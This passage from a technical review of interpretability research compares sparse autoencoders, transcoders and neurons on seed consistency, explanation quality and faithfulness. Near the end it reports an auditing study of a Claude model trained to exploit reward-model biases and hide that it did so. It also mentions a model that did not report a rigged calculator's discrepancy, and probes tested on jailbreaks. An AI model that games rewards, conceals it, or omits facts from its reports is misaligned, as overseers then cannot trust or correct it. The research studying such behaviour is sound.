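They also switched latents off to measure how much each kind matters. To make the comparison fair, they switched off four times as many unstable latents, because these activate on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations and in 11% of those for stable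 latents.

This makes the orphans less worrying for someone who wants a broad picture of what a model represents, but it is less reassuring for safety work, where the important feature may be rare. Frequency is also only a rough guide to whether a latent is shared, because Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that activate more often than latents shared by all nine SAEs.

### Is there one true set of features?

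Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete and universal list of what the model uses. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories that can be divided further. In the preprint, they also remarked that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed. In the conference version, they dropped this sentence and distinguished more carefully between latents and the concepts they may represent.

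Paulo and Belrose's evidence is strongest for wide TopK SAEs. Two earlier studies of GPT-2, by Leask and colleagues and by Braun and colleagues, found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds. The SAEs in those studies had fewer latents and used ReLU with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose's own tests suggest that both choices increase agreement between seeds. But a small SAE that reliably learns the same features may still miss many others, and the L1 SAEs in Gerasimov's comparison explained less of the variance.

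Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should aim for consistency instead of accepting its absence. The ACL conference published their paper in July 2026 as *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M reached a consistency of 0.80, but this is the average cosine between matched latents, not the share of latents that match. In the toy case above, the average is 0.75 even though one latent in three has no counterpart. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs average less than 0.72 on this measure, so the two results differ by less than comparing 80% with 42% suggests. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

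They argue on theoretical grounds that sparsity can make a decomposition unique. If every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ directions, and no two such sums coincide, then enough data determines the directions. In a tiny artificial case with 16 true features and 16 latents, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97. With 160 latents for 80 true features, agreement between runs fell to 0.77, although each run still matched the true features well (0.95). Agreement fell because several latents could represent the same feature, and these latents differed between runs. Real models have an unknown number of features, many of them rare, so nobody can choose the right number of latents in advance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result in another artificial setting, where SAEs recovered only 9% of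 the true features.

Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 ones, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose reported. In the online discussion of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggested that different rates of dead latents might explain part of the conflict, as Brzozowski and Chung note in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026). A latent that never activates learns little and need not resemble any latent in another SAE, so an architecture with many dead latents looks inconsistent if the average includes them. Anyone who compares architectures should therefore report agreement with and without dead latents.

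### When a shared starting point looks like agreement

To make runs more consistent, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Archetypal SAE* that every decoder direction be a weighted average of real data points. On vision models, different runs of these archetypal SAEs agreed much more closely than runs of ordinary TopK SAEs, which had an average matched cosine of about 0.5. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this improvement to the starting weights, because the archetypal runs all began with the same decoder and so agreed perfectly before any training. When they gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia activations, the runs ended up about twice as far apart as those of ordinary TopK SAEs (an average cosine distance of 0.35, compared with 0.17).

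Before treating a match as evidence, a researcher should check that the two SAEs had different starting weights, since SAEs can share them by accident. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. This may partly explain why an earlier study succeeded in matching features between neighbouring layers in that collection.

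*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) applied Paulo and Belrose's test to SAEs trained on different amounts of data. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE using a variant of TopK and trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its latents with one trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, the figure was 29%. Both SAEs trained on less data had reconstruction scores close to that of the full-data SAE, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that individual latents will reappear. But in two of the three matched pairs that the paper gives as examples, the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely with different seeds, so the runs probably shared their starting weights. If they did, independent runs might agree even less.

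### A theory in which true features exist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the most direct challenge to the view that there is no true list. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few "atoms" out of a large fixed set. They then prove that an SAE too small to hold all the atoms will still recover the most common ones, if training gets close enough to the best possible reconstruction. An SAE with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover atom $i$ when

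$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the atom is active, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms rarer than the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. On this account, SAEs can disagree about rare atoms while agreeing on common ones.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest with 131,072. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59%. Feature splitting also reversed in some cases. For example, a latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so splitting may come from setting $k$ too low. However, raising $k$ made Paulo and Belrose's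 SAEs agree less.

These results make it plausible that a core of common features exists. They don't show that most of a wide SAE is stable, because 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the largest SAE. Peng and colleagues also varied the size and the data rather than the seed alone, so they did not repeat Paulo's experiment.

### Are the features useful anyway?

If an SAE is only a useful decomposition, it should help with practical tasks. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes to do this and tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to generalise better than an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations, because it would have fewer chances to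 learn irrelevant patterns, but it did worse. After this and other disappointing results, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

The SAE did help Smith and colleagues find misleading patterns in their training data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found SAEs promising for this at first, but then got similar results with simple methods that don't use SAEs.

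Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the DeepMind test was a poor measure of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better, since the test never uses anyone's understanding of what the latents mean. He prefers tasks where people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier should ignore. In his example, a classifier that guesses people's jobs from their biographies relies on gender, and researchers remove the gender-related latents without needing data labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well there, which makes the example less impressive. A member of the DeepMind team answered that SAEs still have to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

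Both sides saw some value in using SAEs to generate hypotheses about a model. This does not require a unique set of features, because a researcher who finds a suspicious latent can test its effect directly, whichever seed produced it. Failing to find a suspicious latent is much weaker evidence, because an SAE trained from another seed might have contained one.

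## How to choose between sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how explanations fare inside the model

An SAE learns to rebuild activations without learning how the model produced them. Researchers who want to follow a model's computation can instead train a transcoder, which learns to imitate one of the model's MLPs. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Belrose compared the two and advised researchers to switch from SAEs on MLP outputs to transcoders. Belrose suggested that transcoders might be better and invented a new version, the skip transcoder. Paulo trained most of the networks and ran the experiments. The paper lists all three as equal contributors.

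### What a transcoder learns

Suppose an MLP receives the vector $x$ and outputs $y$. An SAE trained on the MLP's output reconstructs $y$ from $y$ itself, while a transcoder predicts $y$ from $x$. Both are trained to minimise the squared error $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$, so they differ only in their input.

The SAE encodes the MLP's output, so its latents show what the MLP produced but not what caused it. A transcoder latent has an encoder direction in the MLP's input and a decoder direction in the MLP's output, so it links a cause to an effect.

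The skip transcoder adds a direct linear path:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2$$

$W_1 x + b_1$ gives every latent a value, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest. Multiplying by $W_2$ adds up the latents' output directions, each weighted by its latent's value. $W_{skip}\,x$ applies a linear map to the whole input, with no sparsity constraint, and $b_2$ is a constant. Training starts with $W_2$ and $W_{skip}$ at zero and $b_2$ at the MLP's average output, so the transcoder at first predicts that average for every token.

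Without a skip path, a transcoder with $k = 32$ can move its output in at most 32 independent directions in response to a small change in the input, as long as the same latents stay active. A real MLP can respond in many more. The skip path helps because it can model the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the latents to model the rest.

### Which network scored better

Paulo trained each network on 8 billion tokens and explained its latents with his 2024 pipeline. The table shows scores averaged over about 500 latents at $k = 32$. The last column shows how much cross-entropy loss rises when the network's output replaces the MLP's.

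| Model | Network | Fuzzing | Detection | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | SAE | 74.6% | 70.2% | 1.10% |
| Pythia 160M | Transcoder | 85.4% | 78.7% | 1.23% |
| Pythia 160M | Skip transcoder | 86.4% | 80.9% | 0.73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 80.5% | 75.8% | 1.60% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 84.6% | 79.6% | 0.53% |

On Pythia, nearly all of the gain in fuzzing score comes from the new training target, and the skip path adds only one point. But without the skip path, the transcoder raises Pythia's loss more than the SAE does, and the gap widens at $k = 64$, where the increase is 1.46% for the transcoder and 0.79% for the SAE. The paper's conclusion that transcoders preserve more of a model's behaviour therefore holds only for skip transcoders.

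The Gemma result may overstate the skip transcoder's advantage, because the Gemma SAEs were probably a weak baseline. In the four layers tested, they explained only 17% to 22% of the variance in the MLP's output, even though they received that output as their input. The Pythia SAEs explained at least 76% in every layer tested.

More basically, the scores cover only the latents. Nobody has explained what the skip path, $W_{skip}\,x$, does, and Paulo and colleagues left that for later work. A skip transcoder could produce much of its output through this path and still get excellent scores for its latents, so anyone who uses one should report how much of the output comes from the skip path.

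The other tests did not clearly favour transcoders. Feature absorption was about as common in both kinds of network, though the results were very noisy. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the absorption score was 0.1 for the SAE and 52.0 for the skip transcoder, while in another it was 82.6 and 36.0 (lower is better). Probes that classify text using only a few latents did about equally well with either network. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be better for tracing circuits, the chains of components behind an output, but did not test this.

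They also recommended transcoders to people who plan to train several SAEs on the residual stream, although they had compared transcoders only with SAEs on MLP outputs. In Paulo's 2024 tests, residual-stream SAEs scored slightly higher than MLP ones (a median of 0.81 against 0.79 for fuzzing on Llama 3.1 8B), but the difference is too small to suggest that residual-stream SAEs would have beaten the transcoders. They further argued that training SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream wastes computing power because the SAEs learn nearly the same latents. The evidence for this came from Gemma Scope, whose SAEs shared a seed, which may have exaggerated the overlap.

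### A test where the right answer is known

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which directions an MLP uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a small language model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each MLP and only eight active on any token. Each MLP output is a sum of eight known vectors, which a good dictionary should recover. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest latent was 0.709 for a plain transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE of the same size and sparsity. The transcoder also had lower reconstruction error, at 0.010 against 0.038.

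The SAE had the easier task, since its input was also its target output and the true vectors would have worked perfectly in its decoder. Korznikov and colleagues think it learned other directions that also gave a low error, whereas the transcoder had to predict when each vector would appear. The transcoder still did better when they changed $k$ or the sparsity rule so that its structure no longer matched the MLP's, which suggests that its advantage didn't come just from sharing that structure.

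This is better evidence for transcoders than the explanation scores are, because it compares the latents with the model's actual parts. However, the model has only five layers and is sparse by design. Its sparsity may also explain why a plain transcoder reconstructed the output better than the SAE here but did more damage in Pythia, whose MLPs are not sparse in this way.

### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

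Since 2025, transcoders have become a standard tool for circuit tracing, especially at Anthropic. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, a map of the steps that led to a particular answer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) have since found reasons for doubt. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents are close copies of single neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7. Copies were a minority of the latents, but in late layers they typically accounted for about half or more of all latent activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

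The neuron copies were also the most reproducible latents. When two transcoders with about 32,000 latents each differed only in their seed, about 30% of the latents appeared in both, and more than three quarters of those were neuron copies. With a million latents each, only about 22,000 appeared in both, which is close to the MLP's 20,480 neurons if strong positive and strong negative activations count separately. Choosing a transcoder therefore does not solve the problem of seed dependence.

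Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried using the neurons directly. They kept only the most active ones on each token and trained a linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained to make the predictions accurate, while transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct. Without the correction, the neurons did badly on both measures.

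Transcoders still found some things that neurons missed. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the passage that most activated each one. The latent responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, and transcoder latents combined neurons into a cleaner representation of "red".

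For a late layer, it makes sense to check first whether a transcoder latent just copies a neuron. If so, the neuron is the better unit to study, because it is part of the model and does not depend on a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that SAEs on MLP outputs may be more promising than transcoders for attribution graphs, because these SAEs learn fewer neuron copies and need less compute. They did not test this suggestion, which nearly reverses what Shabalin, Paulo and Belrose recommended in 2025.

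### Do neurons need a dictionary at all?

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of neurons scored much lower than explanations of SAE latents, even though they tested neurons in a favourable form, counting a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 most active in its layer. On Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.62 for neurons and 0.76 for SAE latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, neurons scored 0.55, hardly better than chance, and SAE latents scored about 0.8.

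Later work found neurons more useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron circuits can be as sparse as circuits of SAE latents. In autumn 2026 two publications from Goodfire went further and argued that neurons are readable without any learned dictionary. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the estimate depends on what counts as one job. One of his neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which a strict judge might call two concepts.

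Tigges and colleagues supplied more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on the strong activations. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy.

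These results conflict with Paulo's less than they seem to. His explainer saw 40 passages and could not run experiments, and his scores covered weak as well as strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly harder across a wider range of activations. So Paulo's low scores may be right for a neuron's whole behaviour, and Goodfire's descriptions may be right for the part that matters most in the model. A fair test would apply the same agents and the same range of activations to neurons and SAE latents in one model.

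Whether superposition exists is a separate question. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs, which had 8,192. Each neuron in the dense MLP ended up mixing about 150 neurons from the sparse one, often with unrelated meanings. Cammarata expects a network with too few neurons to learn broader concepts instead of mixing unrelated ones, such as by using one neuron for every kind of car. The dense MLP had little chance to do that, because it had to copy the output of a larger network. The experiment therefore shows that compression can produce superposition, but it doesn't show whether ordinary training does.

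In a reply on LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's conclusions depend on the texts used, and asked for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. This matters for safety because the behaviour people most need to explain is often unusual. But the same objection applies to SAEs and transcoders, which also learn from a particular collection of text.

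### Replacing part of a model with explanations

Ideally, an explanation should be good enough to replace the unit it describes, whichever unit a researcher chooses. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They took a skip transcoder with 32,768 latents on the sixth layer of Pythia 160M and replaced its encoder with a language model that worked from the explanations.

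For each latent, Llama 3 8B read the explanation and a passage, and rated from 0 to 9 how strongly the last token fitted. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gave to each. The resulting predictions were far too high, so they corrected them with quantile normalization:

$$\hat{a} = F_{true}^{-1}\big(F_{pred}(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is Llama's average rating, $F_{pred}(s)$ is the share of its ratings for that latent that are at or below $s$, and $F_{true}^{-1}$ gives the activation at the same rank among the latent's true activations. For example, a rating higher than 99% of the others becomes the activation higher than 99% of the true ones. Most latents are almost always at zero, so most ratings become zero. TopK then kept the 32 largest values, and the decoder turned them into a replacement for the MLP's output.

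The explanations preserved almost none of the MLP's contribution to the model's performance. With the transcoder alone, Pythia performed about as well as a copy trained on 25% of the data. With all the latents simulated from their explanations, it performed like a copy trained on 10% to 15%, about the same as when the MLP's output was replaced with zeros. Predicting that every latent was inactive, without using the explanations, would have worked nearly as well. Without the correction, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. A similar experiment with an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

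Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that fit too many cases. On any token, 32 latents are active and 32,736 are not. A simulator with 99% specificity would wrongly activate 1% of the inactive latents, or about 327. Even if it found all 32 active ones, only 9% of its positive answers would be right. The specificity they observed was about 80%, which produces roughly 6,500 false positives, so at most one positive answer in 200 is correct. To have no more false positives than true positives, the simulator would need a specificity of at least 99.9%. Quantile normalization removes most of the false positives, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero.

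This failure can occur even when scores are good. An explanation with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would get a detection score of 80% on a balanced test, close to the 80.9% average for the Pythia skip transcoder in the 2025 comparison.

The experiment used a very small model and a weak simulator. In Paulo's 2024 tests, Llama 8B got lower scores as a judge than Llama 70B with the same explanations, and current models would do better still. The correction was also imperfect, because Paulo and Belrose could estimate the distribution of Llama's ratings from only 10,000 passages, which already took 327 million predictions. When they matched the ratings to the true activations on the test passages themselves, the result was better than zeroing the MLP. But false positives would have to fall about 200-fold to reach 99.9% specificity, and a better simulator can't recover details that the explanation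 leaves out.

Tigges and colleagues had more success with a related test. Simulating neurons from their descriptions reversed 73% of the restorable damage from switching a neuron off. This result applies to strong activations and to the effect of ablating a neuron, whereas Paulo and Belrose replaced all of a layer's latents at once and the errors added up. It shows that good descriptions can carry useful information about what a unit does, but not that a layer would still work if all its activations were simulated from descriptions.

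### Describing a whole activation at once

Anthropic has tried a method that avoids thousands of separate yes/no decisions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One receives an activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, cut off at the layer under study, is trained to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

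This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the copies on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. They then checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. False claims remained common. Descriptions were more reliable about a text's general theme than about its details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

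Natural language autoencoders did better than SAEs in an auditing test. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause of this behavior even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder had the advantage of starting as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained knowledge of the biases. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

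Each description takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. SAEs take much less compute to run, and their simple encoders are less able to make things up. In one case the researchers used both approaches. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem.
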